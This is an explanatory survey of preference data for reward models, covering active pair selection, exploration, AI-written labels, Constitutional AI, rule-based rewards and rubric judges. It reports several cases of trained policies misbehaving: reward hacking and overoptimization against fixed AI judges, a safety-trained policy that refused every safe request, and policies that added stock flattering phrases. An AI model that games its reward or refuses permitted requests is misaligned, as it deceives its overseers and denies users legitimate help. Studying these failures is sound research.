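
### Why disagreement is worth more than a near tie

A reward model can predict a 50% chance because it lacks data or because the two responses are equally good. An ensemble helps to separate these cases. Suppose four reward models predict how likely a rater is to pick the first response in each of two pairs:

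| Pair | Predictions of the four models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 50% |
| B | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% |

If the rater picks the first response in pair A, the models that predicted 90% become nine times as credible as those that predicted 10%. Reweighting the models raises their combined prediction from 50% to 82%. The rater's answer provides 0.53 bits of information about which models are right. In pair B, all four models gave the rater's choice the same probability, so the answer provides no such information.

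Early tests of choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement had mixed results. Christiano and colleagues found that it helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested it on the human comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. For each of 4,096 labels, their program drew 16 comparisons and picked either the one with a predicted preference closest to 50% or the one with the most disagreement. Neither method worked significantly better than choosing at random. In a separate test with a model as the labeler, disagreement had a rank correlation of at most 0.36 with the ensemble's actual error. Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

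They also warned that their program could only choose among existing pairs, and that newly generated ones might be more informative. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) generated 100 responses per prompt and chose two for a simulated rater to compare. Their best rule, double Thompson sampling, picks one ensemble member at random and takes its top-scoring response, then repeats this until it has a different second response. It matched the results of 30,000 random comparisons with about a tenth as many labels. Choosing the pair the ensemble disagreed on most did very well at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept selecting responses already known to be poor. In these experiments, the reward model only picked the best of the language model's 100 responses, and the language model stayed fixed.

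### A tenfold saving with simulated raters

In March 2026 a Google DeepMind team extended this work to a policy that learns during collection. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other topics. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on real human feedback, stood in for the raters. It scored both responses and then drew a choice at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the labels were noisy. Asghari and colleagues compared four methods:

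| Method | Responses in each comparison | When the models update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two random ones from the starting policy | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Two random ones from the latest policy | Every 25,600 labels, retraining from the start |
| Online | Two random ones out of 16 from the current policy | Every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | The most disputed pair out of 16 from the current policy | Every 64 labels |

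Training 100 separate reward models of this size would take far too much compute. The information-directed method therefore uses one language model to turn each response into a list of numbers, and an ensemble of 100 small networks to turn that list into scores. Each member of the ensemble combines a trained network with a fixed random one, which helps keep the members' scores different where there are few labels. The ensemble increases the parameter count by less than 5%.

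Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every member predicts the chance that a rater would prefer the first response, and the method sends the rater the pair whose predictions vary most. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Predictions varied most for the pair "positive" and "Neutral", and least for "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", where the rater's choice would have provided almost no information.

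Online training had a problem of its own, because performance collapsed after a certain number of batches. Asghari and colleagues fixed this with a small change to the policy update. If *p* is the reward model's predicted chance that response *y* beats the other response, the update moves the policy in the direction

$$\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\right)\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

along with a penalty for straying from a running average of the policy's own recent versions. Suppose *p* is 0.8. Without ε, the better response gets a push of +0.3 and the worse one −0.3. If ε is 0.05, the pushes are +0.35 and −0.25. The researchers don't prove why this prevents the collapse. One plausible reason is that probability taken from a losing response has to go somewhere, and may go to text that no rater has seen. Saving earlier versions or lowering the learning rate also avoided the collapse, but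 with worse results.

The measure of success was the win rate against the starting policy on 1,000 new prompts, with the same simulator as judge. The information-directed method, with fewer than 20,000 labels, matched offline training with 200,000. For the invented team, that would mean spending less than $20,000 on labels instead of $200,000 for the same result.

Choosing disputed pairs accounts for only part of the saving. The periodic and online methods drew their pairs at random and still did much better than offline training, so much of the gain came from keeping the labels current. The simulated raters also never got tired and had no shared biases beyond the simulator's own.

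### One million labels against one billion

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels collected their way would match a billion offline labels. Nobody has run either experiment. They fitted the same kind of curve to the win rates of both methods:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here *n* is the number of labels, and each method has its own *a* and *b*. The win rate is 50% at *n* = *a* and approaches 100% as *n* grows. Setting the two curves equal shows that the number of offline labels needed to match *n* actively chosen ones grows as *n* raised to the ratio of the two *b*'s. If the *b*'s were equal, the tenfold advantage would stay tenfold. For the number of offline labels needed to rise from 200,000 to a billion, the ratio must be about 2.2.

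The projection therefore assumes that both curves keep their shape beyond the data, by a factor of 5 for the active method and 5,000 for the offline one. Because the curves flatten, small differences in win rate also change the projection a lot. If *b* were 0.1, for instance, cutting the share of losses by a tenth would take 2.9 times as many labels.

The square-root law of Aouad and colleagues seems to point the other way, since going from 20,000 labels to 200,000 raises its ceiling by only about 10% when every comparison is relevant to every prompt. But this slow growth also makes large savings in labels easier to achieve, because a method that improved the policy by that 10% would count as ten times as efficient. Going from a million labels to a billion would raise the ceiling by 21%, so a thousandfold saving in labels could mean a fairly modest difference in quality.

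The two results differ on the shape of the curve. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the win rate follows the fitted formula, reward eventually grows in proportion to log *n*, which is faster than √(log *n*). The data that Aouad and colleagues collected barely distinguish these two shapes, but the projection depends heavily on which one is used. If both methods followed the square-root law with different slopes, the measured match between 20,000 active and 200,000 offline labels would imply that a million active labels match about 25 million offline ones, a 25-fold gain instead of a 1,000-fold one.

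The law may not apply to active selection, because its proof requires that the pairs be chosen without knowledge of the rewards. It also doesn't account for similarities between responses, whereas a policy that has learned from earlier answers can write better responses than any in the original pool. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work.

A longer offline run would help show how far the advantage extends. The table shows how many offline labels should match 60,000 active ones under each assumption, starting from the measured result.

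| Assumption | Offline labels needed to match 60,000 active ones |
|---|---|
| The advantage stays tenfold | 600,000 |
| Both methods follow the square-root law | about 770,000 |
| The fitted curves hold | about 2.2 million |

Simulated raters could supply 2.2 million labels for the experiment. It should record the simulator's reward as well as the win rate, since win rates bunch together near 100%. The results would still not show whether the advantage holds with human raters. Repeating the original comparison with human raters would take about 220,000 labels, which would cost $220,000 at $1 each.

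### Researchers disagree about the best pairs

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for labeling pairs where it is still unclear which response is better, which are often not the pairs with the most uncertain reward difference. Suppose the reward difference is between 1 and 5 for one pair and between −0.3 and 0.4 for another. The first range is wider, but it is entirely positive, so the first response in that pair is clearly better. Only the second pair still needs a label, because its range includes zero. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the rewards, a method based on this idea needs close to the minimum number of labels to get every pair in a fixed set right.

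Near ties can take many ratings to settle. If the true difference in reward is 0.1, raters prefer the better response only 52.5% of the time, and distinguishing that from a coin flip takes about 1,600 ratings of that pair alone. A reward model can reduce this number by sharing information between similar pairs, but a team that only wants a better policy may not need to know which of two nearly equal responses is better.

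In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) recommend almost the opposite. They had 30 language models answer each prompt, used an ensemble to predict the quality of the answers, and favored pairs with a large predicted gap. A large language model supplied the labels. Their datasets gave results at least as good as those from standard ways of choosing pairs, with as little as one-sixth of the labels. The recommendations differ partly because Zhao and Jun want to rank every pair correctly, while Melikidze and colleagues want training examples with a clear contrast between good and bad. The reduction in labels also depends on a varied pool of 30 models, which a team comparing its own policy's outputs wouldn't have.

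In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that actively selecting response pairs gave no consistent improvement in win rate over choosing them at random. They used DPO to train models of up to 7 billion parameters on new responses with AI labels. Their selection rule took the prompts with the most varied responses, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. Active selection did prevent some failures. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained for harmlessness with one of the judges, random selection lowered its general benchmark scores by an average of 9.6 percentage points, with huge variation between runs, while active selection left them about the same.

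This result doesn't directly contradict the Google DeepMind one, because Oh and colleagues tested a single rule that doesn't measure disagreement, and they trained without a separate reward model. Asghari and colleagues also found that online training without a reward model performed well short of their method, which uses one.

### Does a policy need a reason to explore?

Theorists also study whether the policy should deliberately try responses whose quality is uncertain, or whether ordinary training will find the good ones. They compare methods by regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over all rounds. A common approach, called optimism, adds a bonus for responses that might be very good.

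*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how optimism can fail. Suppose one answer has a reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0. The algorithm doesn't know how the bad answers compare with the good one, so the bonus makes it produce the bad ones more often. But it draws both responses from the same policy, so raters keep comparing the two bad answers, which doesn't show how either compares with the good one. With a reward range of 1 and a KL coefficient of 0.1, there is at least a 16% chance that this continues for about 11,000 rounds. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and prove that regret then grows much more slowly.

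*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that no exploration bonus is necessary when training includes a KL penalty. The penalty stops the best policy from ruling out any response that the starting policy could write, so some exploration happens anyway. Regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) goes further, showing that under certain conditions total regret stays below a fixed limit however long training continues. However, the bound from Wu and colleagues includes a factor of *e*^(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1, so it shows that greedy training works eventually, but not within a budget of 20,000 labels.

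The bonus seems to help a little. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave a larger bonus to pairs unlike those in past comparisons. After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate on prompts like those used in training was 74.1%, compared with 72.5% for online DPO without a bonus. On more general prompts, it was 92.8% compared with 91.2%. Doubling the weight of the bonus reduced the win rates to 72.4% and 89.6%, slightly below those without a bonus.

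### What selection costs

Selection uses computing power to save labels. Choosing 20,000 pairs, each from sixteen responses, requires generating and scoring 320,000 responses, of which raters see only 40,000. The extra computation is probably worthwhile when a label costs $1 or more, but less so when an AI judge supplies labels for under a cent. Oh and colleagues found that each cycle of selection, labeling and training took about 20 times as long as it did with random pairs.

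Waiting for raters may be a bigger obstacle. Updating after every 64 labels divides 20,000 comparisons into 313 batches. If raters returned each batch within 30 minutes, as Scale AI had to for the 2019 summarization project, the labeling alone would take up to six and a half days of round-the-clock work. With weekly deliveries it would take six years. A team with an ordinary labeling contract would have to choose thousands of pairs at once, and many of them could provide nearly the same information. The simulations don't show how much of the tenfold saving would remain.

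The selected pairs may also be harder for people. When an ensemble disagrees about two responses, they may differ on a technical point that a crowdworker can't check, so raters could take longer and make more mistakes than on random pairs. If raters tend to make the same mistake, active selection would collect more examples of it. The invented team can test for this in its second round by choosing 2,500 pairs by disagreement and 2,500 at random, and having raters label some of each twice. It can then fit two reward models, each on the first round's data plus one of the halves, and compare them on a separate set of random pairs. The test pairs need to be random because accuracy on disputed pairs doesn't show how well a reward model will score ordinary outputs.

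## Having a model write the preference labels

A reward model learns from people's choices to predict which of two outputs they would prefer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model makes the choices instead, following instructions people write to describe a good output. Its choices then train a reward model in the usual way.

This process still uses human judgment. People write the labeling model's instructions, and human ratings have often helped train it. Someone also has to check that its choices match what people want. But people now state their standard once, in words, instead of conveying it through thousands of separate choices.

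### Constitutional AI

Anthropic developed the best-known early version partly in response to its earlier assistant, which often refused to discuss controversial questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced all the human labels about harm with 16 written principles, called a constitution, but kept 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

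The first stage produced better answers for a model to imitate. The researchers took a chatbot trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. They told it to criticize its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite the answer. The new version warned that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy. They did this four times for each of 182,831 prompts. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model wrote the rest. The researchers then trained a fresh model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

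The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and skipping them made little difference with large models.

In the second stage, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate language model chose between them by answering a multiple-choice question based on one of the principles. One principle was to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The researchers used the probability that this second model gave each option as the label, so a label could be 0.8, for example. These fractional labels worked much better than labels of 0 or 1, probably because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

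When the labeling model reasoned step by step before labeling, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues therefore limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 0.99 trains the reward model toward a reward difference of 4.6, while a label of 0.6 trains it toward a difference of only 0.41. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

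The reward model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and the human comparisons about helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the resulting policies less harmful than equally helpful policies trained on human labels for both. The new policies were rarely evasive.

This test was biased toward the AI labels. The human labels about harm came from the earlier project, whose instructions had probably encouraged evasion, while the crowdworkers in the new test were told to prefer answers that explained their objections. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better labeling instructions. People could have followed better instructions too, but Anthropic would have had to pay for new labels. With an AI labeler, a developer can change a principle and run the labeling again.

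Policies trained for too long became harsh, or added stock phrases telling users that they were valued and cared for. The answers seemed to improve after the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction.

Bai and colleagues chose their principles informally and wanted a wider group of people to revise them. Later projects have tried both shorter and longer instructions. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model labels pairs by a single broad principle such as "best for humanity". It first writes its own answer, then refers to that answer when criticizing the two candidates. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is far longer than Bai and colleagues' 2022 list and explains the reasons for its guidance.

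### Rules with yes-or-no answers

If a principle says only to choose the less harmful response, the labeling model has to decide what counts as harm. OpenAI researchers wanted tighter control over when a chatbot refuses and how it phrases a refusal. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke their policy into statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the total reward is

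$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here *R*ᵣₘ is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness, φᵢ is usually the probability that one statement is true, and *w*ᵢ is its weight. Each type of response had only about 20 weights, which a laptop could fit in a couple of minutes. The comparisons used to fit them were synthetic. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, for example, a language model wrote one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer containing the forbidden content.

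Researchers marked the statements as true or false for 518 answers, then used these labels to revise the grader's prompts by hand and reduce its mistakes. The largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, was right 93.6% of the time. A grader trained with about 0.5% as much compute was right 74.8% of the time, and the smallest only 43.8%, so the method needs a capable grader.

Members of the research team then judged the trained policies without knowing which was which. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two.

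| Training data | Avoided unsafe content | Did not refuse safe requests | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based policy scored clearly higher than the one trained on human labels on the combined score, but its lead over the policy trained only on helpfulness is small enough to be chance. The policies differed more on a set of 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. The policy trained on human labels did best by the team's automatic measure, avoiding unsafe content 99.8% of the time, compared with 96% for the rule-based policy and 69% for the one trained only on helpfulness.

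The first policy trained on human safety labels refused every safe request in the test. Only a third of the comparisons for safe prompts included a refusal as a bad answer, so the reward model was trained on too few examples of refusals losing. These safety comparisons made up only 1% of its training data, but that was enough to cause the problem. The researchers had to insert refusals as losing answers and train again. Rule-based rewards avoid this problem because the grader scores every new output, so a needless refusal lowers the policy's reward whenever it occurs.

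Raters also made assumptions that the instructions had not covered. Some favored answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. A written rule can correct that quickly, but Mu and colleagues expect rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks, such as judging an essay.

### AI labels compared with human labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) directly tested what happens when only the source of the labels changes, which neither of those projects did. The researchers took existing datasets of human comparisons, had Google's PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. The reward models and policies were much smaller versions of PaLM 2.

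The order of the two outputs affected the AI labels. When the outputs were swapped, the large model chose the output in the same position 18% of the time, and the smallest model did so 56% of the time. The researchers therefore had the labeler judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

People then judged the trained policies. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the table shows how often they preferred each policy to the starting one. For harmless dialogue, it shows the share of responses they considered harmless, which was 64% for the starting policy.

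| Task | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 71% | 73% |
| Summaries, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue | 63% | 64% |
| Helpful dialogue, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons on summaries and helpful dialogue, neither policy had a significant advantage. This is good evidence that AI labels can replace human ones for such tasks. The harmlessness result is weaker evidence that AI labels are better, because the human labels came from Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers, who agreed with researchers only 63% of the time.

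The policies did equally well even though the reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices. On summaries, they predicted 74.2% of held-out human choices, compared with 79.3% for reward models trained on human labels. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 67.8% and 76.0%. This is another case in which a reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor of its usefulness in training.

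They also report that the AI labeler matched human choices on summaries 78.0% of the time, and compare this with 73% to 77% agreement between people. This comparison favors the AI, because the researchers tested the AI labeler only on pairs where the human rater had been confident.

"RLAIF vs. RLHF" estimates that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human one $0.67. The AI figure assumes two calls, each with 830 tokens of input and 61 of output, at GPT-4's 2023 prices, although PaLM 2 did the actual labeling. The human figure assumes that a rater reads 304 words at Google's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words. AI labels have since become much cheaper, often under a cent.

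### Training a reward model or asking for every score

A developer with an AI labeler may not need a separate reward model. Lee and colleagues also had a language model rate each new output from 1 to 10 during training. They took the average over the ratings it considered possible:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i)$$

If the model gives a 60% chance to a rating of 7 and a 40% chance to 8, the score is 7.4. The researchers then rescaled it to between −1 and 1.

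Direct scoring worked better than training a reward model on the AI's labels (distillation). With the smallest PaLM 2 as the labeler in both cases, people preferred summaries from the directly scored policy 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. The experiment doesn't show why, because direct scoring both avoids the errors a reward model makes when it imitates the labeler and replaces comparisons with ratings.

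Distillation is usually cheaper when there are many outputs to score. Suppose each call to the labeler costs half a cent. Rating the hypothetical team's 2 million outputs directly would cost $10,000, and the team would pay again for every new training run. Labeling 100,000 comparisons in both orders would cost $1,000, and the resulting reward model could score the outputs of several runs for little more than the cost of running it.

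Direct scoring also reduces the distribution shift that makes a distilled reward model stale, because the general-purpose language model was not fitted to the starting policy's outputs. Changes to the language model's instructions take effect immediately, without relabeling data or retraining a reward model.

It is less clear which method is harder to exploit. A distilled reward model has most of the labeler's mistakes and adds its own, while direct scoring has only the labeler's. But the labeler stays fixed during training, so the policy can keep searching for outputs that the labeler overrates. Lee and colleagues picked their final policies partly by reading samples and did not measure how quality changed under much longer optimization. In the story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, some policies trained against AI judges got worse after an early peak.

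### Small judges trained on a large model's verdicts

Developers can also distill a large model's verdicts into a smaller language model that works as a judge. In an early example, *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) used GPT-4 to judge 100,000 pairs of answers for about $4,000, or 4 cents a pair. Zhu, Wang and Wang then trained judges with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters to reproduce GPT-4's scores and reasons.

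The 33-billion-parameter judge gave the same verdict as GPT-4 on 89% of new pairs. It matched human verdicts on a separate test set 75.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4 in an earlier project. A student model can outperform its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are partly random, because training on many verdicts averages out those mistakes. The difference could also come from how the earlier project prompted GPT-4.

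The size of the judge mattered more than the number of verdicts it was trained on. In a simpler version of the method, a 33-billion-parameter judge trained on 3,500 verdicts agreed with GPT-4's verdicts 85.4% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on 100,000 agreed 83.7%. At 4 cents each, 3,500 verdicts cost $140.

Small judges are fast. The smallest one graded 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight A100 graphics processors, giving scores without reasons. At that speed, the invented team could grade all of its outputs, arranged in a million pairs, in ten hours. Small judges also tend to favor the answer in one position. Training the student on each pair in both orders raised from 73% to 79% the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped.

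The student can be even smaller. *MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) links similar questions, and a graph neural network uses those links to predict the rewards for some answers from the known rewards for others. In one test, the rewards were an AI judge's verdicts on answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Training with the predicted verdicts worked better than training only on the answers the judge had graded.

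### Consistent mistakes

The first AI label on a pair is valuable because AI labels have little noise, but further AI labels on that pair are nearly worthless because they share the same bias. Suppose each human rater is wrong at random on 25% of pairs, and an AI labeler is always wrong on the same 10%. A single AI label is then about as accurate as a majority vote of five people, which would cost $5 at $1 a label. Adding people would make the vote more accurate, while the AI labeler's error would stay at 10% however many labels it gave.

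Asking the same model repeatedly can make its labels worse. Lee and colleagues had the model generate 16 explanations for each verdict, with some randomness, and averaged the resulting preferences. Agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on the amount of randomness.

An AI labeler trained on human ratings may also inherit the raters' biases, such as a preference for longer responses. Its labels can then agree closely with human labels even though both reward the wrong thing.

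### Does the improvement come from a stronger teacher?

Another objection, from Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, is that the gains attributed to AI feedback may come mainly from bringing in a better model. Many projects first trained a model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then improved it using comparisons by the stronger GPT-4.

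The researchers trained several open models on the same set of prompts. For models that first learned to imitate GPT-3.5's answers, AI feedback raised win rates by more than 10 percentage points in most cases. But models that only imitated GPT-4's answers did as well or better without feedback. When GPT-4 both wrote the answers for imitation and gave the feedback, the feedback added little, and the same was true of Claude. The test even favored feedback, because the model that graded the results had also labeled the training comparisons.

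They think this happens because feedback can only be used to choose among the answers in the data. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, the student's actions ranked around the 40th percentile and the teacher's around the 80th. Training the student on comparisons of its own actions improved it, but too few of those actions were good for it to catch up with a student that copied the teacher.

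Sharma and colleagues do not extend the result to human feedback, because people often find it easier to recognize a good answer than to write one. They also think AI feedback could do better if the comparisons included enough good answers. They used DPO with a single batch of comparisons, so they never collected feedback on the improved policy's answers.

Imitation also requires a better model to imitate, and the developer of the strongest model doesn't have one. In Lee and colleagues' experiment on helpful dialogue with direct scoring, the labeler was the same model as the starting policy. People still preferred the trained version 66% of the time, a gain that a stronger teacher can't explain. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) also studies labelers that aren't state-of-the-art models. It trains a weak model on the available labeled data and has it label a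 much larger set.

The objection still matters for small teams. A team with access to a much stronger model should try training on that model's answers before paying for a more complicated feedback stage.

### Dividing the labels between people and a model

Simply pooling human and AI labels may not improve on human labels alone. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, people preferred summaries from the resulting policy to those from the starting policy 71% of the time, compared with 74% when the reward model was trained only on human labels. The difference was not statistically significant. Both sets of labels covered the same dataset, so the AI labels added little new information.

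A team can instead send people the pairs the AI is most likely to get wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) has a general-purpose language model label everything, trains a reward model on those labels, and then uses the reward model to score the same pairs. A label is probably wrong if, for example, the "losing" answer scores well above the "winning" one, because the label then contradicts the pattern in the rest of the data. People correct the suspect labels, and the process repeats. *RLTHF* reports matching the quality of fully human labeling with a minority of the human work.

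Checking labels that don't match the reward model's predictions works best for finding isolated mistakes. If the AI labeler always favors longer answers, the reward model learns to favor them too, so its predictions match the biased labels and the check misses them. People therefore also need to label some pairs chosen at random.

Swapping the order of the outputs can also reveal doubtful labels, but it can flag too many. At the 18% rate that Lee and colleagues measured, 100,000 pairs would include 18,000 on which the labeler picked the same position in both orders. Checking them all would use 90% of the budget of 20,000 human comparisons, and many would be near ties, where a human choice adds little.

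Luo and colleagues used true rewards for 20% of their data and had a graph network predict the rest. The data came from mathematics, coding and question-answering tasks with checkable answers. A 3-billion-parameter policy trained this way reached an average score of 77.0, which is 97.3% of the 79.1 it reached with all the true rewards. But training on the labeled 20% alone gave 75.7, so the predictions closed only about 39% of the gap to 79.1. For a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, they closed 69% of the corresponding gap.

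That method extends reliable labels to new outputs but doesn't correct a biased labeler. A simple statistical correction is to use human labels to learn how the AI's choices differ from people's. If *q* is the AI's probability that output A is better and Δ is how many hundred words longer A is, the team can fit

$$P(\text{people prefer } A) = \sigma\left(a \log\frac{q}{1-q} + b\,\Delta\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function. Suppose the fit gives *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.5, meaning that the AI overrates length. If A is 200 words longer and the AI gives it a 70% chance of being better, the corrected chance is 46%. Two coefficients need far fewer labels than a whole reward model does. But the correction covers only biases that the team thinks to include, and it moves the labels toward what raters choose, which may also be wrong.

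The hypothetical team could have its own staff mark about 500 outputs while they write and test the labeling instructions, as OpenAI's researchers did. It could then buy 100,000 AI comparisons, with each pair judged in both orders, for about $1,000. It could spend the remaining $19,000 on human comparisons: 3,000 of random pairs, to measure and correct the AI's bias; 6,000 of pairs with suspect labels; and 10,000 of new outputs as the policy changes.

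Before training a policy on the mixture, the team should check whether the AI labels help. It can train one reward model on the human labels it has so far and another on those labels plus the corrected AI labels. Raters can then compare the two models' best-of-16 picks on 300 prompts. This costs $300, which the team can take from the budget for later rounds.

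## Using an AI judge with a rubric as the reward

OpenAI's rule-based rewards for refusals used a short list of statements for each type of response. Rubrics extend this idea to almost any task. People or a language model write a list of weighted criteria for each prompt, and an AI judge scores every output against it while the policy trains. As in Lee and colleagues' direct scoring, the judge's scores are used as the reward without a separate reward model.

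### From criteria to a reward

1. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, often 16.
2. A program sends each response to the judge along with the prompt and its criteria.
3. For each criterion, the judge writes a short explanation and then a verdict of true or false.
4. The program combines the verdicts into one reward.
5. The training algorithm makes responses with above-average rewards more probable. A common choice is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which subtracts the average reward of the responses to the same prompt and divides by their standard deviation.

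Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g*ₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so a response earns credit for avoiding them.

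The example below uses four of the seven criteria in a medical rubric from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The prompt is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The two answers are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the standard dose formula | 5 | True | True |
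| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | False | True |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | False | False |
| Gives the full dose without mentioning the risk of correcting too fast | −1 | True | False |
| **Reward** | | 5/15 = 0.33 | 11/15 = 0.73 |

Answer A recommends the full calculated dose of 780 mEq, which is dangerous, but still gets a third of the credit for using the right formula.

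The reward for answer B can be wrong because of the judge or because of the rubric. The judge might wrongly infer from the small dose that the answer explains why the dose is partial, and raise the reward to 1. Answer B might also contain a false claim about another drug. Its reward would still be 0.73, even with a perfect judge, because the rubric has no criterion about other drugs.

A judge can read the whole rubric and give a response one rating from 1 to 10, instead of marking each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues got somewhat better results with the single rating, but it makes it harder to see why a response got its score.

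### Judges with nothing but a prompt

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made the early case for AI judges. GPT-4 compared chatbot answers, and the researchers checked its choices against those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

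Zheng and colleagues also found several biases. When they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. To test for length bias, they padded 23 answers with reworded copies of the answers' own lists. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Some judges also seemed to favor their own answers, but there was too little data to be sure.

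A rubric judge that marks one response at a time can't favor the first of two, but it can still favor length.

GPT-4 was also bad at grading mathematics, even on problems it could solve. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, apparently because the answers it was grading misled it. It failed in 6 trials when it first solved the problem in the same reply, and in 3 when it solved the problem separately and then used its own solution as a reference.

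### Judges trained to reason

Later projects trained judges to prepare in this way. *GRAM-R²* (2025) describes generative reward models, which can write out an analysis before giving a preference. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train judges on comparisons with known answers. The judges learned to outline criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck the responses.

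*RM-R1* (2025) trains a judge to write a rubric and then apply it. On a benchmark covering chat, mathematics, code and safety, its best model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 83.9. Nemotron-340B-Reward, an ordinary reward model about ten times as large, averaged 69.5. The gap was 32 points in mathematics but only 3 in chat, so reasoning seems to help most on problems that have to be worked out.

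A judge can also evaluate the same response several times and combine the resulting rewards by voting. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) does this with a 27-billion-parameter judge that writes a set of principles and critiques each time. This improved its judgments more than using a larger model did, at sizes up to 671 billion parameters.

As with ordinary reward models, a judge's good benchmark score doesn't guarantee good results in training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a stronger judge as the reference and found overoptimization with judges that don't reason. Reasoning doesn't always prevent overoptimization, since Raychev and colleagues' larger policies declined early.

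### How a rubric spreads expert time

A rubric applies to every response the policy writes to one prompt, but not to other prompts. A comparison covers only two responses, and a reward model has to generalize from it to other prompts. If the hypothetical team spread its 2 million outputs over 20,000 prompts, each with its own rubric, it would get 100 scores per rubric, as many as each comparison supported. But writing a rubric takes longer than making a comparison. If an expert paid $125 an hour needs 20 minutes per rubric, $20,000 pays for only 480 rubrics.

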